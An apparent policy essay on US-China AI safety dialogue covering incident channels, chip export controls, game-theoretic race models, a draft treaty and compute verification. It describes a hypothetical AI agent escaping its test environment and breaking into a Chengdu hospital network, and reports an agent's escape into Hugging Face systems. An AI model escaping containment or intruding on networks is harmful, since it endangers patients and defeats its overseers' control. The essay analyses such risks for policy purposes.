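Critics can object that a safety exchange would help a rival build better models. Testers checking whether a model can break into a network have to get the best possible performance out of it, and their techniques would also help an attacker. Developers can train a model to pass a good set of test questions. Methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product. American officials are already suspicious. Before the May summit, the White House science office accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

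Singer's answer is to set limits in advance on what each side explains. Neither should reveal how it prompts a model to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. The US government would consult its AI companies beforehand to avoid giving away trade secrets. American testers could, for instance, describe an experiment in which two groups of beginners attempt a laboratory task, one with a model's help and one without. To teach Chinese testers how to measure the danger without showing them how to create it, the Americans could explain how many people they need and how they grade the results, but keep the task secret.

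Much of this knowledge is already public. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a white paper from the Chinese company Tencent already referred to American evaluations. This makes the exchange less risky but also less valuable, since officials would add little by repeating published papers. It would be more useful to share what testers rarely publish, such as which tests gave misleading results and what score should delay a release. Sharing this would not ease China's shortage of chips, which is a bigger obstacle for its developers than a lack of safety methods.

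The objection applies to some exchanges much more than others. Sharing an incident notice transfers almost no capability, and sharing a test design transfers little if the test questions stay secret. Alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend, is harder to share safely because the same methods also make the models better products. MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment on their agenda, but the objection is stronger there than they acknowledge. A cautious government would begin with incident notices and test design.

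### A hypothetical break-in at a hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing an AI agent on security tasks. On a Friday night the agent gets out of its test environment, finds a password someone left exposed online and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's scanners and appointment system soon stop working, and doctors send ambulances elsewhere.

Something similar has already happened between companies. According to Xiao, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it. The Chengdu case would involve two governments, and one would have reason to suspect the other.

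Suppose first that there is no working channel. Within hours, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. They can tell that the intruder is skilled, but not who sent it. The company's engineers discover the escape on Saturday morning, shut the agent down and call their lawyers, but don't alert Washington. When Chinese diplomats contact the American embassy, its staff, who know nothing about the escape, deny any involvement, just as they would if American spies were responsible. By Sunday, Chinese leaders have to decide whether to wait, accuse the United States in public or strike back at an American network.

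With a working channel, the same weekend could go differently:

1. The company's monitoring staff notice the escape on Friday night and call the American contact point, under an arrangement made beforehand.
2. The American duty officer sends a short notice to the Chinese contact point. It says that a company's agent has entered a hospital network in Chengdu without any government direction, lists the servers it is using and gives the time at which the company will shut it down.
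3. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the notice and passes the details to the hospital. Its engineers block the servers and change the stolen password.
4. Chinese investigators compare the notice with the hospital's own records. If the traffic came from the listed servers and stopped at the stated time, the American account becomes more believable.
5. The company reports which files the agent copied, and the two governments agree on what to tell the public.

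None of this requires the company to hand over the model or explain how it works, but the company does have to notice quickly. If it doesn't, China has to send the first message, as a question, and an American official has to find the right company.

The records can't prove that no government directed the agent. An intelligence service might disguise an operation as an accident, and China would be right to keep that possibility in mind. But a spy who wanted to stay in the network would not send an early notice, because the hospital would learn from it exactly which connections to cut. The timing and detail of a warning can therefore make it credible even between governments that don't trust each other.

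### What unofficial talks have contributed

Experts outside government discussed many of these ideas before officials did. The longest-running effort is the Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, which began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Two private foundations have funded it, and the participants have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rested on mutual interest, not trust.

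One practical result is a pair of glossaries, in which American and Chinese experts separately defined the same terms. Differences in definition matter in a negotiation. The Chinese word *anquan*, for instance, can mean "safety" or "security", so two delegations could agree to discuss it and arrive with different subjects in mind. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) considered the glossaries particularly useful.

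The dialogue's influence on official policy is harder to establish. In 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* proposed an understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions as an early win. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle that November. Sullivan (2026), Biden's former national security adviser, described this in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* as their first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on this principle among the dialogue's contributions.

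The experts didn't invent the principle, however. Camp and Bachman note that the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and that American officials publicly urged China to follow in 2024. The dialogue more plausibly helped Chinese experts get used to the idea and find acceptable words for it. The origin of the incident channel is similarly uncertain. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. Bessent later took up both subjects, but nobody has shown that the Treasury got either idea from Tsinghua.

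The usual participants may also be the wrong people for the next stage. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that most came from foreign policy or the military, with few scientists or people from industry. Camp and Bachman agreed, and made bringing in more technical experts one of their four recommendations. They also proposed an official dialogue on military AI, a leaders' summit that included AI, and work with Britain and Japan in case talks with China failed. They preferred military to commercial subjects because Trump did not want to burden American companies. Siddiqui and colleagues would divide the work by forum:

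- Governments would discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors.
- Standards bodies would handle the safety of commercial products.
- Industry groups that label AI-made content would bring in Chinese companies.
- Unofficial talks would take up newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI systems.

Better experts alone would not be enough. Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander, blame the failure in Geneva in 2024 partly on a mismatch between American technical specialists and Chinese diplomats. But the Chinese delegation also included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, according to Camp and Bachman's list, so the mismatch explains only part of the failure. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" in the podcast and put more of the blame on preparation, because the two sides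 had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. He wanted them to agree on one before they met again. In early September 2026, Xiao wrote that Beijing had still not publicly set out a clear agenda, and that this left Americans to propose many of the topics.

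## The case against expecting much from talks

Most sceptics accept that some dangers threaten both the United States and China, but they doubt that talks will change what either government does while each thinks the other is trying to win. The American sceptics include former Biden officials as well as Trump supporters, and Semafor found in May that the debate did not divide neatly by party. Chinese sceptics make a similar argument, but say that the United States is the country that can't be trusted.

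### The American case: a lead protects better than a promise

McGuire makes the fullest American argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He agrees that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries, and that they will eventually have to cooperate. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists, so it won't accept a limit that stops it catching up. Even if it did sign one, he argues, nobody could verify that it complied.

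Unlike an agreement, a technological lead doesn't depend on China keeping its word. McGuire argues that the smaller the American lead, the more easily China can use its own AI to threaten the United States. A large lead would also make any later agreement easier to enforce, because China would expect better American models to detect a breach. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the day after the Shenzhen summit that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

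McGuire estimates that much tighter export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He bases this on China's shortage of chips, since he expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. The shortage is real, but his estimate of how many months it would add to the lead is a guess. Chinese developers have stayed within about eight months of the frontier with far less compute, so tighter controls might delay them less than he expects.

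American sceptics also suspect that China wants the talks for other reasons. McGuire cites Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, heard similar complaints in Beijing this spring. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that advisers and laboratory directors objected to export controls, limits on renting chips and blacklists of Chinese firms, always in that order, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. This is good evidence that China wants relief on chips, but it doesn't show that China wants nothing else, and Beijing agreed to the September dialogue without any relief.

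The opposite fear is that a safety agreement would slow only the United States. Courts, reporters and their own staff scrutinize American companies, so a broken promise would probably become public. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn what a Chinese laboratory was doing.

McGuire adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that concessions hastened the Soviet Union's decline. Beall heard the same view when he praised US-Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Washington and Moscow signed their first such agreements within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and McGuire thinks Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare. Chinese officers have also left American calls on military hotlines unanswered during crises,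 and calls on a line for AI incidents could go unanswered too.

Few of these sceptics oppose all talks, however. McGuire would limit talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure" on chips. Beall wants a "competition floor", above which the United States competes without restraint and below which the two countries coordinate on weaponised and runaway AI. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also favours continued conversation, but warns that finance ministries may negotiate binding commitments because these look good at a summit. These proposals for talks are close to the narrow deal that MacCarthy and Schonander support. The larger disagreement is over what the United States should do about chips in the meantime.

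### The Chinese case: safety rules could keep China second

Chinese sceptics see the same combination of talks and chip controls as containment. To them, the American government seems to be using safety as a pretext for staying ahead when it says the danger is shared and then blocks the equipment China needs. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

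Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, made a more detailed prediction in July, which Asia Times reported. Chen expected the talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on technology. He also thought Washington wanted global rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage, and that its containment policy would become more obvious after the midterm elections in November. Much of this has proved accurate. The September text set no limits, and new chip restrictions followed less than two weeks after the elections, though a scandal at Nvidia strongly influenced the timing.

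China's fear of permanent disadvantage is understandable. If the United States and China both stopped training larger models, American companies would keep their lead for as long as the agreement lasted, while Chinese companies would give up their chance to catch up. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would also apply to both countries' companies, but it would mostly affect Chinese ones.

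This helps explain how people in China reacted when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called in September for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Trump and Xi both rejected the idea. Many in China saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The Chinese objection is strong against a freeze but much weaker against an incident channel, because a warning about an escaped agent does not change either country's rank.

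Xiao finds contradictions in both governments' policies. Washington wants to discuss shared risks but treats China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat, and has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on security grounds. Beijing asks for technical talks free of politics but has published no clear agenda for them. Each government also backs its own international grouping. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, and some in Washington saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains.

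Xiao worries that a cycle of restrictions and counter-restrictions will undermine the dialogue. He could be more critical of Beijing, because Xi calls for AI that always stays under human control while Chinese companies publish models that anyone can run without safeguards.

### The race as a two-player game

Both groups of sceptics think restraint is dangerous if the other side does not follow. A simple game makes that argument more precise. The United States and China each choose to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. The numbers are invented for illustration.

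| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, *T* |
| United States races | *T*, 0 | 2, 2 |

*T* is the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, and the outcome depends on its size.

Suppose first that *T* is 5. If China restrains, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore always the better choice, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talk alone can't fix it, because even an American president who fully trusted a Chinese promise to restrain would do better by racing.

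Now suppose that *T* is 3. If China restrains, the United States does better by restraining too, because 4 is more than 3. If China races, racing is still better. The right choice now depends on *p*, the probability that China restrains:

- Restraining pays 4*p* on average.
- Racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2.

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, or when *p* is above two thirds. When *p* is 50%, the expected payoff is 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing. When *p* is 80%, it is 3.2 for restraint and 2.8 for racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Talks can help here, because anything that makes each side more confident that the other will show restraint may raise *p* above two thirds.

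The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that a state which arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when being cheated harms them less. In the example, if the payoff for restraining alone were 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. Early warning that the other side had begun to race could have that effect. Jervis also thought the dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell the two apart. They are hard to tell apart in AI because it is dual-use.

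Even when *T* is 5, restraint can be the better choice if the game is repeated. Suppose each country would respond to a breach by racing in every later round. Cheating would then gain a country one point once and lose it two points in each later round. Restraint is better as long as each side can detect cheating and the chance of another round is always above one third. But if the winner of one round could dominate the loser permanently, there would be no later round in which to punish cheating.

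*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race between teams that can move faster by neglecting safety, where the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. More teams, more hostility between them and better information about one another's capabilities could each raise the danger. The last result counts against full openness between the two governments, though incident notices and test designs seem safer to share than a detailed comparison of strengths. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that the timescale matters a great deal. When a developer can achieve supremacy quickly, those who ignore precautions win the race, which harms everyone else.

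So the sceptics' case depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. Leads have so far lasted only months, which suggests that *T* is lower, because racing alone brings profits and a temporary military or intelligence advantage but not lasting control. However, AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. If an eight-month lead let the leader improve its models ever faster, the follower might never catch up, and *T* would be very high.

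A higher risk of a disastrous accident, however, makes racing alone less attractive, because a country that races ahead with a system it can't control may be the first one the system harms. But leaders act on what they believe, and in July Trump said of AI that "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win". A president who thinks so will act as if *T* were 5, whatever its true value.

The real countries are also less alike than the two players, which creates a problem for McGuire's plan. A wider gap would lower China's reward for racing, because China would expect to lose, and might make it more willing to accept limits. But it would also raise the American reward for racing. McGuire imagines a negotiated settlement that also places modest constraints on American AI, but he doesn't explain why the United States would accept them once it was two years ahead. A Chinese sceptic would see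 that settlement as the permanent second place that Chen warned about.

### Chip controls before and during the talks

American officials have kept export controls out of the AI talks, but the controls have still affected the talks. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and of AI chips from 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of computing power to most countries. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the caps.

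Trump then tried allowing some chip sales under licence. Just before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each from Nvidia. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that Nvidia could sell China no more than half the number it sold in the United States, that an American laboratory had to check every shipment, and that the deal included a 25% revenue share. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the sales a threat to the American lead.

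None of the chips had shipped when the summit ended, and in November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders". MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, explains that the Chinese authorities would rather buy weaker chips from Huawei for a while than depend on chips that Washington can cut off at any time. MacCarthy concludes that export controls mainly speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. That may be true in the long run, but Chinese companies were renting advanced American chips in other countries, so they still wanted them.

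China, in turn, can restrict exports of rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need for magnets and motors. It tightened its controls in 2025 in retaliation for American tariffs, and in May 2026 its rare earth exports were still about half their earlier level. Each country can therefore hurt the other's industry, and neither gave way in Beijing.

The hardest test came in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

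According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of the computing in a modern AI campus. Data centres that already provide more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

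In its announcement of the rule, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, therefore also helped to write the restriction that came into force during the summit. This gives Chinese sceptics strong evidence that the talks and the controls belong to one policy. The rule is also close to what McGuire had called for, which was an end to the renting of restricted chips.

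American sceptics can point to a different episode, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), in which Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, China did gain some leniency from good relations. But the administration was protecting its wider relationship with China, and nothing connects the delay to the AI talks.

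More restrictions may follow. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, require companies to track their chips and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new curbs just before a meeting. With Congress involved, a president who wanted to honour that request might be unable to.

### The dispute over copied models

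Chips are only one way to catch up. Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, partly makes up for a shortage of chips. It became the subject of a diplomatic dispute after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

On 21 July Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Xiao notes that China's Commerce Ministry responded to the talk of sanctions by accusing Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

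Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts the complaint but not all the conclusions Washington has drawn from it. Every AI laboratory uses distillation, often on its own models, and nobody can ban it in practice, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk would punish companies that use fraud on an industrial scale to get those answers, but would not restrict distillation itself.

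He also thinks that copying explains less of China's progress than many American officials believe. DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough in January 2025 came mainly from a change in how it trained its model, and Moonshot developed its own method for making many agents work together. Ending the copying would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. This makes an 18- or 24-month lead less likely, because the United States would have to block both chips and copying, and Chinese engineers would have to find few ways around the chip shortage.

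Sanctions would also make the incident channel less useful. Moonshot makes Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models in the world, so the Chinese government would need the company's help to trace an accident or an attack that used the model. Under American sanctions, Moonshot would have little reason to let its engineers share what they knew with Washington.

### How far the replies go

Supporters of the dialogue can point out that it continued through November. Thorbecke had written that the Nvidia scandal extinguished "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy disagreed on 13 November, three days before the new chip rule, and the summit went ahead. Xi called for closer coordination on AI the day before the summit, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). On his return, Bessent reported an understanding on human control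 of military decisions.

This is good evidence that China won't walk out whenever Washington tightens controls, but it is little evidence that the talks are useful. A dialogue is easy to continue when neither side has to do much, and there is no public evidence that the incident channel has carried an alert. The first real test will be whether a government sends a warning that embarrasses it.

In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials offer another reply. They argue that talks give Washington a view of China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington can gain this even if Beijing doesn't negotiate in good faith. The complaints Beall heard, for example, showed him which American restrictions hurt most. But Chinese officials learn from the meetings too, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests that two rivals who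 know more about each other may hurry more.

The strongest reply is that the country leading in AI also benefits from fewer accidents abroad. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (quoted in Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). An American lead may deter a deliberate Chinese attack, but not an agent that has escaped from its developer. A Chinese model two years behind the frontier could still shut down an American water system by accident, and a company under pressure to catch up has more reason to skip the tests that would catch such faults.

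That gives the United States a selfish reason to want better-tested Chinese models, whether or not it trusts Chinese promises, but gives China no new reason to accept a limit on its models' capabilities.

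## The case for binding limits, and whether compliance could be checked

Supporters of binding limits agree with the sceptics that talks alone won't stop the United States and China from racing, and conclude that the two governments need to commit to much more. The United States can use an incident channel to tell China that an American agent has escaped, but the channel doesn't stop an American company from building a more capable agent, or a Chinese company from trying to catch up. Supporters argue that both countries will slow down only if they are bound by a limit and each can check that the other is keeping to it.

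The case for binding limits depends on how dangerous the most advanced systems would be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, consider mutual restraint the rational choice for each country. In the race game, that is true only if a country gains little by racing alone, for instance because it could not control the system it had built. AI researchers disagree about that risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the risk lower, though a government might find even 5% intolerable.

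### From shared red lines to a draft treaty

Chinese and Western scientists have jointly called for global action on AI safety since October 2023, when they held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants in the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

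In Venice that September, the group turned to how governments could enforce such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to prepare for emergencies, set up a framework for developers to demonstrate that their models are safe, and fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists focused on AI that escapes human control and called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

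Their most recent statement, issued in London in 2026, addresses a more immediate danger. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expect people with little technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They asked governments for coordinated prevention, which is closer to the narrow deal than to a treaty. Leading scientists from both countries have shown in these dialogues that they can agree on a text, but none of them can commit a government.

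A wider campaign began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed. The campaign wanted the limits to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" but left governments to choose them. A follow-up report, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), discussed seven areas, from the manipulation of children to autonomous weapons. Governments have less than a month before the deadline, and no such agreement is close.

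Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, have described in the most detail what a treaty would contain. Their draft aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. Miotti and Wasil (2023) had earlier drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

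Its main limits apply to the number of operations used in training and to the chips that perform them:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Developers may train a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve in writing, after examining the code and data.
- Developers may not use more than 10^23 operations to improve a model that existed before the treaty.
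- Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared facility open to inspection.

The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training another model like it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict before training a model what it will be able to do. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, since better methods would otherwise let developers make dangerous models within the limit.

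An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. The EU and other parties could join discussions by invitation. A technical body would keep the chip records, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China. If a government or company broke the rules, the parties would first use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

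China and the United States could also each veto inspections of their own territory, because a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site needs the agreement of the whole Council. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could respond by leaving the treaty, but it would still have no proof of a violation.

The draft would also freeze the competition in a way neither country would like. Companies could keep running their existing models, which would hold China in the permanent second place that its sceptics fear. The United States would lose the chance to turn its much larger stock of chips into a bigger lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that loss, along with the benefits of AI that the world would forgo and the risk that governments would abuse the monitoring. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

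Some Chinese officials have said things that supporters of binding limits find encouraging. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, telling the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". This is well short of an offer to stop, and in September 2026 both Xi and Trump rejected a slowdown.

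### Proposals from 2026

The proposal to ban superintelligence gained political supporters in September. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls by world leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical measures to follow. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill in Washington on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Because an American law could not bind Chinese developers, ending the race would also require a treaty.

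Most of the newer technical proposals would slow development rather than stop it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later stages of training. A company would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

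Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a useful research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, for example, that in the data Kaplan released, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A company could therefore comply with Pachocki's limit and still make its models much more capable.

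*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting how companies divide their computing power. Each company would record the purpose of every job its chips run and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's compute used for research to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. A company could keep its customers and most of its revenue, which would make the rule easier to accept than the MIRI treaty, but the company would have to let outsiders see much more of how it works.

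### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists think the United States and China could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would deter both countries from trying. The rivals could begin with spying and covert attacks on the training run, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations and, as a last resort, bomb these facilities.

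The idea is attractive because it requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that it already described the situation, since both countries have capable hackers and large data centres are fragile. They wanted the powers to make their threats clear and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. No equally clear event marks a bid for AI dominance. Companies improve their models every few weeks, and a foreign government would have to judge from outside which training run was intolerable. Sabotage would fail if the government waited too long, and would hit a commercial project if it acted too early.

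Sabotage might also achieve very little. A covert attack could spoil a few weeks of training, but the company would then resume from a saved copy of the model. Bombs could destroy one data centre but would leave the staff, their methods and any copies stored elsewhere. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would also be an act of war against a nuclear power, so a leader might reasonably doubt that the other side would do it.

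A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres, bury them or spread the work over many sites. That would make verification harder, so the threat of sabotage could undermine a treaty before anyone had negotiated it. Yet the MIRI draft depends on a similar threat. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated at declared sites, partly so that other countries could quickly disable them if a government broke the treaty. A country would have to be very confident in the treaty before it disclosed those sites to a rival that could disable them.

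### How each side could check the other

The most common objection to a treaty is that nobody could tell whether the other side was cheating. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart concluded that verification is likely feasible for many agreements, even at short notice, if governments have the political will and the monitored countries cooperate to some extent. Scher's institute campaigns for a treaty, so that conclusion deserves some caution, but the paper also lists difficulties, including cheaper training methods, training spread over several sites and the problem of telling what a chip is doing when its owner wants to hide it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also think that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

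Most other checks would depend on a chip register. Under the MIRI draft, each country would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors could then compare the list with sales records and with the chips on site. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only ASML sells.

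Governments could start such a register within months, but it would cover only the chips that somebody had declared or sold openly. Millions of older chips are already in use, some have already been smuggled, and China is building its own supply chain, which foreigners know less about. An accurate register would also show rivals how much computing power a country has and where it is. This information is probably more sensitive for China, whose total is smaller and less certain.

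Satellites and power monitoring work without the other side's permission, and intelligence agencies already use them. They can reveal new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. Because the observers stay outside, a rival learns nothing that it could not already collect. But even at a known site, images give only a rough idea of the computing power, as the wide range of estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus showed. Images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

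Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check the seals and measure the traffic between machines. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. Two measures could partly solve this problem. The operator could declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. The chips could also be connected with slow cables. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow cables would allow ordinary use and prevent most large-scale training.

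Inspectors could start using seals, cameras and slow cables soon after a treaty, though nobody has tested the whole system on a working AI data centre whose operator wanted to cheat. Reinforcement learning would be hard to tell apart from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases. On-site inspection would also reveal the most to a rival. The MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to training code and data but forbid them to remove storage devices. American companies that won't describe their security to Chinese experts are unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into their server rooms.

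Checks built into the chips could reduce that exposure. A chip might keep a tamper-proof record of its work, or block its own use in a training run above the limit, and report only that it had complied. Nobody has a version that would withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing one would take two to five years, with weaker versions possible in months. They had seen little progress by late 2025. They think technicians could retrofit existing chips in another year or two if the chips' locations were known.

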